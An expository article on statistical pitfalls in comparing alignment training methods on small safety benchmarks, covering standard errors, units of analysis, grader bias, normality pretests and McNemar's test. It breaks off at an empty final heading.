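# Statistical errors in comparing alignment methods on small benchmarks

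## What is compared, and where the uncertainty comes from

An alignment method is a training or prompting procedure meant to make a language model behave as its developers intend, for example by refusing dangerous requests. Three training methods are common. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train a model further on examples of good answers, which it learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of two answers is better, developers train a second model to predict those judgements, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of judged pairs but no second model, and trains the language model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

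Researchers usually compare two alignment methods by training one model with each, giving both models the same prompts and counting the acceptable answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts together with a rule for scoring the answers, and each prompt is an item. *SafeEvo* (2026), a study of how safety training changes models, is typical. It trained models with SFT on refusals and with DPO on safety preference pairs, tested the resulting models on harmful prompts from two public collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, and used another language model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to decide which attacks had succeeded.

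Such a comparison produces a table of percentages, often with the best one in bold. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observes that the bold type does not necessarily mean anyone has tested whether the lead could be due to chance. A lead can shrink or reverse when somebody repeats the comparison, and how much it changes depends on whether they choose new items, resample the answers, retrain the models or redo the grading.

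### Sixty items, two methods

Take a benchmark of 60 items. The model trained with method A passes 39 of them, or 65%. The model trained with method B passes 30, or 50%. Miller proposes to think of the items in any benchmark as independent draws from a much larger, unseen pool of similar items. Each model then has a true pass rate over the whole pool, and the observed rate is an estimate of it. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically strays from the truth over repeated draws of 60 items. For pass/fail scores it is

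$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{60}} \approx 0.062,$$

or about 6 percentage points for A. For B it comes to 6.5.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which gives 53% to 77% for A and 37% to 63% for B. The "95%" describes the procedure. If many researchers each drew 60 items and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate. The share that actually contain it is called the procedure's coverage, and with few items this formula's coverage can fall below 95%.

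The simplest measure of effect size is the difference between the two pass rates, which is 15 points in A's favor. (It can also be expressed as an odds ratio. A passes 39 items and fails 21, while B passes as many as it fails, so A's odds of passing are 1.86 times B's.) The comparison depends on the interval around this difference. The two standard errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 8.9 points and a 95% interval from −2.5 to +32.5. The true difference could therefore be anything from a slight advantage for B to an advantage for A of nearly a third of the scale. This calculation treats the two models as if they had answered separate sets of items. A paired comparison uses the fact that they answered the same ones and usually gives a narrower interval.

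The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the two models had the same true pass rate. Here the gap is 1.68 standard errors, so p is about 0.09. This is not the probability that the models are equally good, because the calculation assumes that they are.

A researcher who declares a difference whenever p falls below 0.05 accepts a Type I error rate of 5%, so they will declare a difference in about five of every hundred comparisons between equally good models. This rate holds only if the standard error is correct. If it is too small, the true rate can be far higher, and a reader cannot tell this from the p-value alone.

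A test's power is its probability of detecting a real difference. Suppose the true pass rates are 65% and 50%. A comparison on a fresh set of 60 items would then be significant only about 39% of the time, so it would miss the real 15-point improvement more often than not. With 60 items, the true gap would have to be about 25 points to reach the conventional 80% power. Detecting a 15-point gap with that power would take about 167 items. At these pass rates, an observed gap on 60 items must reach 11 items, or 18 points, to be significant, so every significant result would overstate the true gap of 15 points.

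### Where the variation comes from

One source of uncertainty is the choice of items. Another 60 prompts of the same kind would contain a different mix of easy and hard ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise and shows that it exists even for models that never vary their answers. In Wang's example, two deterministic models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right while the other gets 52. A new draw of 100 questions would typically move either count by about 5, so the lead of 2 is no evidence of greater skill. Accounting for this uncertainty lets a researcher generalise from the benchmark to other items like it.

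Benchmark authors seldom draw their items at random, although the standard error treats those items as a random sample from a larger pool. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduce language-model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling, most of them alongside other selection methods. Authors more often wrote the items by hand or took them from earlier benchmarks. The pool is therefore usually imaginary, and the confidence interval covers other prompts the same authors might have written, but not the requests that users will send.

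Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Wang calls this prediction noise. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that taking one answer as representative of everything the model might have written is a form of what psychologists call the fixed-effect fallacy. The analyst treats something random as fixed and attributes its variation to the prompt.

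This part of the noise shrinks when researchers sample each item several times and average. Miller works through a case that happens to fit method B, in which the chance of passing is spread uniformly between 0 and 1 across items, with a mean of 50%. One third of the variance in the scores then comes from differences between items, and two thirds from randomness in the single answer to each item. With four answers per item, B's standard error on 60 items would fall from 6.5 points to 4.6. With unlimited answers it would fall only to 3.7, because resampling doesn't change which 60 items are used. Wang's measurements on real benchmarks suggest that this case is plausible, since prediction noise typically exceeds data noise when two models answer the same items.

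Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable word, does not reduce the total variance in Miller's true-or-false example. Items the model would answer correctly 60% of the time all become passes, and items it would answer correctly 40% of the time all become failures. The total variance is the same as with a single sampled answer per item, but averaging over repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

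The training run is one source of uncertainty. The model that answered the 60 items came from a single run of method A. A different random seed yields a different model, which can score differently. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which five runs of the same fine-tuning ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 in harmfulness. Repeated runs are needed to draw conclusions about the models a method will produce in future.

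Grading adds uncertainty. If a human or automated grader passes 39 of A's answers, a second grader, or the same grader with a reworded rubric, might pass 36. Measuring this variation would show how far the result holds under other reasonable graders, but hardly any comparisons do this.

### The claim decides the unit

The unit of analysis is whatever a researcher counts as one independent observation. The right unit depends on the claim being tested, not on the size of the data file or the software, because the claim determines what would be repeated to check the result.

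| Claim | What a repetition would draw afresh | Unit of analysis |
|---|---|---|
| This model passes more of these 60 items than that model does | answers | sample |
| This model would pass more items of this kind | items, and answers to them | item |
| This method produces better models | training runs, tested on items | training run |

The claim in the top row is sometimes the right one. Wang gives the example of a driving-theory test whose questions are public. If only the listed questions matter, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has named the top two rows. Its *New Report*, a summary of Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the listed questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance across the broader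 universe of similar ones. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, so two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and both results can be correct. The error is to compute an interval for benchmark accuracy and then use it to support a claim about generalized accuracy.

The most common way to understate the standard error is to count samples when the claim is about items. Suppose the researchers draw ten answers from B to each of the 60 items and treat all 600 as independent, which gives a standard error of 2.0 points. If the items range evenly in difficulty, as in Miller's case, the correct figure is 4.1. Ten answers to one item share that item's difficulty, so they carry much less information about other items than ten answers to ten different items would. An interval half as wide as it should be gives a Type I error rate of roughly one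 in three, instead of the one in twenty the researchers expect.

Rewording a prompt raises the same problem, though less obviously. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested whether fine-tuning makes models more self-interested, using 30 questions, each worded six ways. Kaplan counted the 180 resulting prompts as 30 observations because a model that gives a self-interested answer to one paraphrase tends to do the same for the others.

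For the claim in the bottom row, the 60-item example contains one observation per method. A researcher who extended the benchmark to 60,000 items would know very precisely how the two models differ, but would still not know how much of that difference comes from the methods and how much from the seeds.

### When a language model does the grading

Most safety benchmarks ask for free-text answers, which many research teams now grade with another language model. Two recent measurements of the noise this adds seem at first to disagree. Kaplan had one grading model label the same 600 replies twice, got the same label 98.5% of the time, and attributed only 2 to 16% of the variability in comparisons to the grader. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three different models grade 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate,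 a safety benchmark. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between graders over particular answers accounted for another 16.7%.

The two results are compatible because Kaplan measured whether a grader agrees with itself, while Messing measured whether graders agree with each other. A grader can give the same wrong score every time. In Messing's simulations, ordinary confidence intervals contain the true value less often as items are added to the benchmark, because the intervals narrow around a value that the choice of grader has already shifted.

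Suppose that in the 60-item example A and B each truly pass 30 items, but A writes longer answers, and the grader mistakes 9 of A's 30 failures for passes because they are long. A then scores 39 and B scores 30. On 6,000 items of the same kind, the scores would be 3,900 and 3,000, and the p-value would be close to zero. No statistical test on the items can remove this bias, because every such test takes the grades as given, and adding items only makes the false difference look more certain.

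A grader's blind spots cancel in a comparison if they affect both models equally, and Kaplan argues that comparisons therefore largely escape this problem. That may be true for two versions of a model that write alike, but alignment methods often change how long or how cautious the answers are, and grading models respond to both. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) constructs a case with 60 items per condition in which new instructions made a system's feedback shorter and 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, while the grader rewarded length. The raw grades showed a difference of −0.08 points, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98, which is effectively a tie, even though the grader agreed closely with human labels (an intraclass correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect). Only a correction estimated from 15 randomly chosen items per condition, which a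 person had also graded, recovered a gain of 1.43 points.

Arawjo's simulations considerably weaken the usual defence of a grading model, which is that it agrees closely with people. In the simulations, a biased grader giving pass/fail grades had an agreement of 0.81 on Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and still produced false positives in about 37% of comparisons. Fraser and colleagues cite the same kappa for the grader that comes with SORRY-Bench, a widely used safety benchmark. The agreement figure alone therefore cannot rule out that this grader favours a particular method, though nothing here shows that it does.

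### How small the benchmarks are, and how rarely anyone reports the uncertainty

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) compared SFT, SFT followed by DPO, and several newer methods on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 basic prompts, ten for each of 44 kinds of harmful request. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which studied defences against attacks spread over several turns of conversation, used five safety sets of 500 to 1,400 dialogues, plus sets of 250 and 340 prompts to test for needless refusals. Near a 50% pass rate, an unpaired comparison on 440 items has 80% power only for gaps of at least about 9 points, or about 5 points on 1,400 items.

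Many comparisons are far smaller. Kaplan's harmful-request test used 35 HarmBench questions and could reliably detect only shifts of at least 11 to 23 points, depending on the models. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), on safety training for a Portuguese-language model, includes tests of four to six questions on a single seed, which it rightly labels exploratory. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), each of three teams compared untuned, SFT-only and SFT-plus-DPO models on 50 prompts of its own and 100 from the other teams. On one team's own prompts, the SFT-only model won 5 times and the SFT-plus-DPO model 6 times, with 30 ties and 9 prompts on which both failed. The paper reports a significance test for each pair of models, but the test compares the mix of outcomes on a team's own prompts with the mix on the other teams' prompts, so a small p-value is not evidence about which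 model is better.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arawjo, citing this figure, adds that not all of those papers chose the correct statistics. The review covers papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024, so it is indirect evidence about how people use benchmarks to compare alignment methods today. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail proportions, typically reported as single figures without confidence intervals.

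*ShallowDefend* is unusual in that it reports a 95% interval beside every score and warns that the data settle some of its safety conclusions much better than others. Readers usually have to calculate the uncertainty themselves. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports a new best method on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of conversational skill, with a win rate of 25.15% against 24.60% for DPO. If each item counts as a plain win or loss and the analysis is unpaired, a lead of 0.55 points needs about 47,000 items to be significant.

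## Testing for normality before choosing the main test

To test whether a difference in scores could be due to chance, many researchers choose a statistical test based on those same scores. They first run a Shapiro-Wilk test, which checks whether the scores could plausibly have come from a normal distribution (a bell curve). If they could, usually meaning that p is above 0.05, the researchers run a t-test; otherwise they use a rank test. The Shapiro-Wilk test is called the pretest, and the whole routine is called a two-stage procedure.

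A t-test compares two means by dividing their difference by its estimated standard error. The p-value comes from the t distribution, which describes how this ratio varies by chance when the true means are equal and the data are normal. When both models have answered the same items, the usual version is the paired t-test, which uses the difference between their scores on each item.

Rank tests replace each value with its rank by size, so an extreme value affects the result only through its rank. The Mann-Whitney U test does this for two separate groups, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test does it for paired differences. For the Wilcoxon test, the analyst ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If the differences are symmetric around zero, this total should be about half the sum of all the ranks.

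*SciCom Wiki* (2025), which presents a digital library for science videos and podcasts, uses a normality pretest to choose the main test separately for each row. Four of its five efficiency comparisons failed the pretest, two of them narrowly (p = 0.042 and 0.046), so it used the Wilcoxon test for those four. The fifth passed (p = 0.13), so it used a t-test there.

### What the pretest measures

To compute the Shapiro-Wilk statistic W, the analyst sorts the *n* values from smallest to largest, writes them as $x_{(1)}, \dots, x_{(n)}$, and calculates

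$$W = \frac{\left(\sum a_i x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}.$$

The weights $a_i$ depend on the expected value at each position in a sorted normal sample. *Informal versus formal judgment of statistical models* (Bishara, Li and Conley, 2021) describes W as a measure of how straight a Q–Q plot is, where the plot graphs the sorted data against those expected values. A perfectly straight line gives W = 1. The p-value is the probability that a normal sample of the same size would give a W at least as low as the observed one.

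Passing a normality test on ten items is weak evidence of normality, because even badly skewed data often pass. Midway and White (2025), in *Testing for normality in regression models*, simulated 10,000 samples of each kind and found that strongly skewed (lognormal) samples passed 39% of the time with 10 values, 7% with 20 and almost never with 50. Samples that departed less from normality, drawn from a bell curve with its tails cut off, passed 96%, 93% and 75% of the time at the same sizes.

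With many items, a normality test has the opposite problem and detects departures too slight to matter, since real scores are never exactly normal. Meanwhile, the t-test becomes less dependent on normality. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (Urbano, 2026) stresses that only the mean has to be approximately normal, and by the central limit theorem it becomes so as the sample grows, for almost any distribution of individual scores. In the simulations of *Against normality testing* (2023), the t-test kept a correct Type I error rate even on asymmetric data, except in very small samples.

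Bishara and colleagues partly defend the pretest. They blame the large-sample problem on the fixed 0.05 cutoff, which a researcher could tighten as the sample grows. They also tested the common advice to judge normality from a graph. In four experiments, people who looked at graphs distinguished normal from non-normal data less well than the formal tests did, even after 400 practice trials with feedback and a financial incentive. García-Pérez (2012), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity*, a review of common statistical errors in psychology, argues that judging by eye would not help because the choice of test would still depend on the data, and nobody could calculate the effect on the error rates.

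### False positives among the samples that pass

Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012), in *To test or not to test*, measured that effect for the formal pretest. They simulated pairs of groups from the same population, so every significant difference was a false positive. The population was exponential (strongly right-skewed), uniform (flat between 0 and 1) or normal, and each group had 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 values. They set the pretest's significance level at 0.100, 0.050, 0.010 or 0.005. They either tested each group separately and required both to pass, or ran a single pretest on the pooled residuals (each value minus its group's mean). For every combination, they drew pairs until 10,000 had passed, then ran a t-test at the 5% level on each passing pair.

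With the pretest at the usual 0.05 level, these percentages of the passing pairs gave a false positive:

| Population | Pretest applied to | 10 per group | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | each group | 7.9 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 16.8 | 18.8 |
| Exponential | pooled residuals | 9.6 | 31.7 | 61.1 | 83.9 | – |
| Uniform | each group | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Uniform | pooled residuals | 5.2 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 37.7 |
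| Normal | each group | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Normal | pooled residuals | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

Without any pretest, the t-test's error rate stayed between 4.4% and 5.8% for all three populations, so the higher error rates came from the pretest, not the skew. Making the pretest harder to pass raised the error rate further. With 30 exponential values per group and each group pretested separately, the rate rose from 10.8% at a pretest level of 0.005 to 17.0% at 0.100.

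Rochon and colleagues explain this by selection. The pretest picks out samples that happen to look normal, and those are unrepresentative. In exponential data, they are the samples without the long right tail, so their standard deviations are too small. Their means still vary as much as those of unselected samples, because the shape of a sample from an exponential population is independent of its mean. The t-test therefore divides a difference of ordinary size by a standard error that is too small. A standard error that is 30% too small is enough to raise the error rate from 5% to about 17%.

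Selection also affects the pairs that fail the pretest and go on to the Mann-Whitney test. With ten uniform values per group and each group pretested separately at the 0.005 level, the Mann-Whitney test gave 23.3% false positives. Usually only one of the two groups fails, so the test compares an unusual group with an ordinary one, which makes a false positive more likely.

### The error rate of the whole procedure

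These rates apply to a researcher who keeps collecting data until a batch passes the pretest. Most researchers instead analyse the data they have and use the pretest to choose the main test. Rochon and colleagues also simulated this approach, with 100,000 pairs from each population, and the problem nearly disappeared. The Type I error rate of the whole procedure was between 4.7% and 5.6% across all 120 combinations of population, group size, pretest level and version.

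Both findings are correct, because the overall rate is a weighted average:

$$P(\text{error}) = P(\text{error}\mid\text{pass})\,P(\text{pass}) + P(\text{error}\mid\text{fail})\,P(\text{fail}).$$

With skewed data, larger samples raise the t-test's Type I error rate among pairs of samples that pass the normality pretest, but far fewer pairs pass. For exponential data with 10 values per group and the pretest applied to pooled residuals at the 0.05 level, the error rate is 9.6% for the t-test among passing pairs and 3.4% for the Mann-Whitney test among failing pairs. The overall rate is 5.5%, which implies that about a third of the pairs pass. With 20 values per group, the t-test's rate rises to 31.7%, but only about 2% of pairs pass, so the overall rate is 5.2%.

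This weakens García-Pérez's case against preliminary tests. He cites a long series of studies and concludes that the two-stage approach has "severe effects" on both kinds of error. Rochon and colleagues discuss several of the same studies and observe that those studies measured the error rates of single branches of the procedure rather than the whole. They call pretesting formally incorrect and unnecessary, but found that it did little harm in the cases they examined.

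Midway and White reach a similar view from ecology. Among 50 biology and 50 ecology papers that used the Shapiro-Wilk test, they found that 90% of the biology papers and 70% of the ecology papers had tested the raw data when they should have tested the residuals. They then simulated the consequences for normal, truncated and skewed data, three group sizes and four effect sizes. Depending on the branch and the data, the t-test and the Mann-Whitney test differed in power by only about 1 to 3 percentage points on average. Even among skewed samples that had passed the pretest, false positives stayed close to 5%, far below the rates in the table above, because Midway and White pooled the raw values of both groups before the pretest. If the groups come from the same population, the pooled values contain no information about which value belongs to which group, so pairs of samples that pass are no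 more likely to have a large difference. Residuals do depend on the grouping, so testing them, although it is the textbook method, carries a higher risk of false positives than testing the pooled raw values.

The loss of power is sometimes larger. Rochon and colleagues compared two exponential populations, one with twice the mean of the other, using 30 values per group. The t-test alone detected the difference 72% of the time and the two-stage procedure 61%, because the pretest sent nearly every pair of samples to the rank test. Bishara and colleagues show the opposite for another skewed distribution, where the rank test is more powerful, so there is no general rule about whether the pretest raises or lowers power. They also found that choosing by formal pretest gave the main test slightly more power than choosing by eye.

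### Two tests, two hypotheses

Rochon and colleagues drew both groups from one population, so the means were equal and the ranks were evenly mixed. The t-test and the rank test should then both find no difference, and switching between them does no harm. But two alignment methods can easily have equal means and differ in other ways, in which case the two tests have different correct answers.

Suppose a grader scores two models' answers to 12 items on a scale from 0 to 100. Model A scores higher on 11 items, by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 11 points, and 66 points lower on the remaining item. The gains add up to 66, so the mean difference is zero and the t-test gives p = 1. In the Wilcoxon test, the gains receive ranks 1 to 11, which add up to 66, and the loss receives rank 12. This imbalance gives p = 0.03.

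The two tests give different results because they test different hypotheses. The t-test checks for a difference in average score, on which the models tie, while the Wilcoxon test checks whether the differences are symmetric around zero, which they plainly are not. A developer who wants better answers to most prompts might prefer A, but the same developer might prefer B if the item with the 66-point loss is a request for help with a weapon. A Shapiro-Wilk test cannot settle which of these matters, yet the two-stage procedure uses it to choose the main test and therefore the hypothesis. On these 12 differences, W is about 0.47 and p is far below 0.001, so the procedure selects the Wilcoxon test and reports a significant advantage for A.

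(The t-test is not reliable here either. With 12 items and one enormous outlier, its p-value is a rough approximation at best. It does at least concern the mean.)

Urbano measured how far the tests diverge when the mean is what matters. He drew differences from a skewed distribution with a mean of exactly zero and counted how often each test was significant at the 5% level:

| Items | Paired t-test | Wilcoxon signed-rank test |
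|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.4% | 0% |
| 50 | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| 500 | 5.2% | 62.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.0% | 100% |

More data brings the t-test's error rate closer to its nominal level, but makes the Wilcoxon test more likely to detect the asymmetry. A pretest would make matters worse, since at 500 items it would reject normality in practically every such sample, and the researcher would then use the Wilcoxon test. The overall error rate of about 5% that Rochon and colleagues found therefore does not apply to skewed paired differences.

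In further simulations, Urbano based the degrees of skew on 53,703 comparisons between real search systems. Alignment benchmarks may be more or less skewed. The problem also occurs with unpaired data. *Hypothesis testing for two population means* (2018) simulated separate groups with equal means and found that the Mann-Whitney test almost always gave too many false positives, while Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances, kept to its nominal rate in most scenarios.

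### Two published uses

In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) studied whether fine-tuning on harmless data makes models less safe. They compared SFT with DPO, and separately compared four fine-tuning techniques that train only a small number of parameters. The safety score was the percentage of 330 harmful prompts to which a model responded safely. They trained each configuration three times, removed failed models, averaged the remaining runs, and paired configurations that differed only in the factor under study. They ran a Shapiro-Wilk test before each analysis, and every test rejected normality, so they used rank tests instead, the Wilcoxon test for two groups and the Friedman test for four.

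Since every pretest gave the same answer, the results are the same as if the researchers had chosen rank tests in advance, and the selection that Rochon and colleagues describe could not have affected them. Taraghi and colleagues report that safety fell by 2.58 points on average across all the fine-tuned models and that the Wilcoxon test was not significant, but that test's hypothesis is not about the average. Some combinations of model and technique lost far more safety than others, and a few large losses can pull down a mean while adding little to a sum of ranks. The non-significant result is therefore poor evidence that the average loss was due to chance. A t-test would have tested the average loss, though it might have been non-significant too.

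The same caution applies to SFT and DPO. Their mean effects on safety differed by less than 2 points and their medians by less than 1, with no consistent advantage for either. They differed more clearly in spread, as the standard deviation of the change in safety was 9.85 points after SFT and 3.45 after DPO. Neither a t-test nor a Wilcoxon test is designed to compare spreads.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, Jaaouine and King (2025) studied prompting methods rather than alignment training. They asked six language models to summarise eight scientific abstracts and compared six ways of wording the request with a plain one, which gave 48 paired differences for each wording and each measure of similarity between summary and source. Their methods section describes the two-stage routine, with a paired t-test for differences that pass the normality test and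 a Wilcoxon test for those that fail. The pretests disagreed, with 32 of the 60 Shapiro-Wilk tests passing and 28 failing.

If Jaaouine and King had followed the routine for each comparison separately, 32 of their results would have been about means and 28 about symmetry around zero. They avoided this by using the Wilcoxon test throughout, because almost half of the comparisons had failed the normality test and they considered 48 a small sample. Using one test is an improvement, but their reasons are weak. In Urbano's skewed example, the t-test had an error rate of 5.6% for the mean at about that sample size. Jaaouine and King's hypothesis is about the median, which the t-test does not test, but the Wilcoxon test does not test it either when the differences are skewed, because it also takes their sizes into account. As a safeguard, they counted a result only if a bootstrap interval for the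 median also excluded zero.

A more serious problem with their data, which no normality test could reveal, is that the 48 differences come from only eight abstracts. Six summaries of the same abstract probably have much in common, but the t-test, the Wilcoxon test and the pretest all assume independent observations. *Violating the normality assumption may be the lesser of two evils* notes that statisticians generally regard normality as the least important of the standard assumptions of regression models, though it is probably the best known.

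### Pass/fail scores

Most safety benchmarks record only whether a model passed each item. The difference between two models, A and B, on an item is 1 if only A passed, −1 if only B passed, and 0 if they had the same result. Data with only three possible values cannot be normal, so a normality test is unnecessary.

In the 60-item example, A passed 39 items and B passed 30. If A alone passed 17 items, B alone passed 8, and the models agreed on the other 35, then W is about 0.8 and p is far below 0.001. No other division of 60 items among the three values would pass the normality test either, so the pretest always leads to the Wilcoxon test.

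In its standard form, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test drops the 35 zeros. The 25 remaining differences are all of size 1 and share the same rank, so the test only compares the 17 differences in one direction with the 8 in the other. With the usual normal approximation it gives p = 0.07, as does the paired t-test on all 60 differences. In Urbano's simulations, both tests kept close to a 5% error rate on symmetric discrete data with 50 or more items. For pass/fail scores, the pretest has only one possible outcome, and that outcome makes almost no difference to the result. McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which the models disagree, is designed for such data.

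### Fixing the test in advance

García-Pérez lists three ways to avoid a pretest. Researchers can use procedures whose error rates have been derived with the preliminary step included, but few of these exist. They can also use classical tests that tolerate violations of their assumptions, or modern robust methods developed for irregular data. Rochon and colleagues add that evidence about the shape of the distribution should come from outside the data under analysis, for example from earlier trials or a pilot study. Benchmark users often have access to older models' scores on the same items, so they can check how skewed the differences between those models are before training a new one.

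The choice of main test depends mostly on the kind of score and the quantity the researcher wants to make a claim about.

| Scores | Quantity of interest | Test to name in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, same items | difference in pass rates | McNemar's test |
| Numerical, same items | difference in mean score | paired t-test, or a bootstrap interval |
| Numerical or graded, same items | how often A beats B | sign test, which counts wins and losses |
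| Numerical, separate sets of items | difference in mean score | Welch's t-test |

The Wilcoxon test is still useful when there is independent reason to expect the differences to be symmetric. In that case, it also tests the mean, and a few extreme values affect it less than they affect the t-test.

In the 12-item example, a researcher interested in the average score would choose the paired t-test as the main test and find no significant difference. One interested in how often A gives the better answer would choose the sign test, which compares 11 wins with 1 loss and gives p = 0.006. Either could also report the other result, provided they had specified their main test beforehand.

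## Two methods on the same items: the paired comparison

McNemar's test and the paired t-test both require information that a table of pass rates doesn't contain, namely which items each model passed. In the 60-item example, A passes 39 items and B passes 30. Suppose the results overlap like this:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 25 | 14 |
| **A fails** | 5 | 16 |

The models get the same result on 41 items and disagree on 19. A wins 14 of the disagreements and B wins 5. The difference of 9 items is A's 15-point lead.

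### Why sharing the items helps

Write $a$ and $b$ for the two models' scores on an item, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$. The variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(a-b) = E\big[\big((a-\mu_a)-(b-\mu_b)\big)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(b)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b).$$

The covariance is positive when the items one model passes tend to be the items the other passes. An unpaired analysis omits this term.

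In the example, the two variances are 0.2275 and 0.25, which add up to 0.4775. The covariance is the share of items both models pass minus the product of their pass rates, or 0.417 − 0.325 = 0.092. Subtracting twice the covariance from the sum leaves 0.294, a 38% reduction. An unpaired comparison would need about 97 items per model to be as precise as this paired comparison with 60 items.

Miller computes the paired standard error directly from the differences $d_i = a_i - b_i$ and their mean $\bar d$:

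$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

The standard error of A's lead over B is 7.1 points with pairing and 8.9 without it. Pairing narrows the 95% interval for the lead from [−2.5, 32.5] points to [1.2, 28.8].

The paired standard error is smaller whenever the covariance is positive. Miller splits each score into the model's underlying chance of passing the item and the random variation in the particular answer. This variation is independent between the two models, so the covariance comes entirely from the underlying chances and is positive when the same items tend to be hard for both models. The two standard errors are equal when the covariance is zero. When it is negative, the paired one is larger but still correct, because the unpaired formula understates the uncertainty. A researcher with item-level results therefore has no reason to compute both and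 pick the smaller.

If the two variances are equal, the share of variance that pairing removes is simply the correlation between the scores. (Miller's own illustration contains a slip here. For two models with graded scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5, Miller puts the saving at a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. The formula gives 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, a saving of half.)

### Five p-values for one lead

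The usual unpaired z-test assumes that both models have the same true pass rate and estimates it from all 120 results, which gives 57.5% and a standard error of 9.0 points. The lead is 1.66 standard errors, so p is 0.097. (Using each model's own pass rate gave 0.09 earlier.)

McNemar's test uses only the 19 disagreements. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted it to check whether compressing a language model has damaged it. If two models are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test computes the probability that 19 tosses split at least as unevenly as 14 to 5, in either direction:

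$$p_{\text{exact}} = 2\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{19}{k}\Big(\tfrac12\Big)^{19} \approx 0.064.$$

The mid-p version counts half the probability of the observed split plus the full probability of anything more uneven, which lowers the p-value by 0.022 to 0.041. The asymptotic version approximates the coin-toss distribution with a normal curve and divides the difference in wins by the square root of their total, $(14-5)/\sqrt{19} = 2.06$. Some textbooks add a continuity correction, which first reduces the difference by 1.

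| Test | p |
|---|---|
| Unpaired z-test | 0.097 |
| McNemar, asymptotic with continuity correction | 0.066 |
| McNemar, exact | 0.064 |
| McNemar, mid-p | 0.041 |
| McNemar, asymptotic | 0.039 |

The exact and mid-p versions differ because 19 disagreements can split in only a few ways. The next more uneven split after 14 to 5 is 15 to 4, which has an exact p-value of 0.019. At the 5% level, the exact test is therefore significant only when the split is 15 to 4 or more uneven, so its Type I error rate with 19 disagreements is 1.9%. The mid-p test is also significant at 14 to 5, which raises the rate to 6.4%. But the number of disagreements varies from one set of items to the next, and the mid-p test's error rate averaged over this variation can stay below 5%.

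Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated each test's average error rate for 9,595 combinations of pass rates, strength of association and sample sizes from 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test's error rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. The mid-p test's rate was always below 5%, while the asymptotic test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the combinations but never went above 5.4%. The exact test is more conservative and therefore has less power. For a 25-point difference, it needed an average of 49 pairs to reach 80% power, compared with 43 for the mid-p test. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact test or the continuity correction. Their advice is probably right for most benchmark comparisons, though the exact test is the only one of the four with a guaranteed error rate for any number of disagreements.

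Researchers who rely on software may not notice that they have chosen a version of McNemar's test. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that turns a table of item scores into a difference, a p-value and an interval. Its McNemar function uses the exact test below 25 disagreements and the continuity correction above that, the two versions that Fagerland and colleagues reject. For A and B, it would return a p-value of 0.064.

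### When the choice of test decides significance

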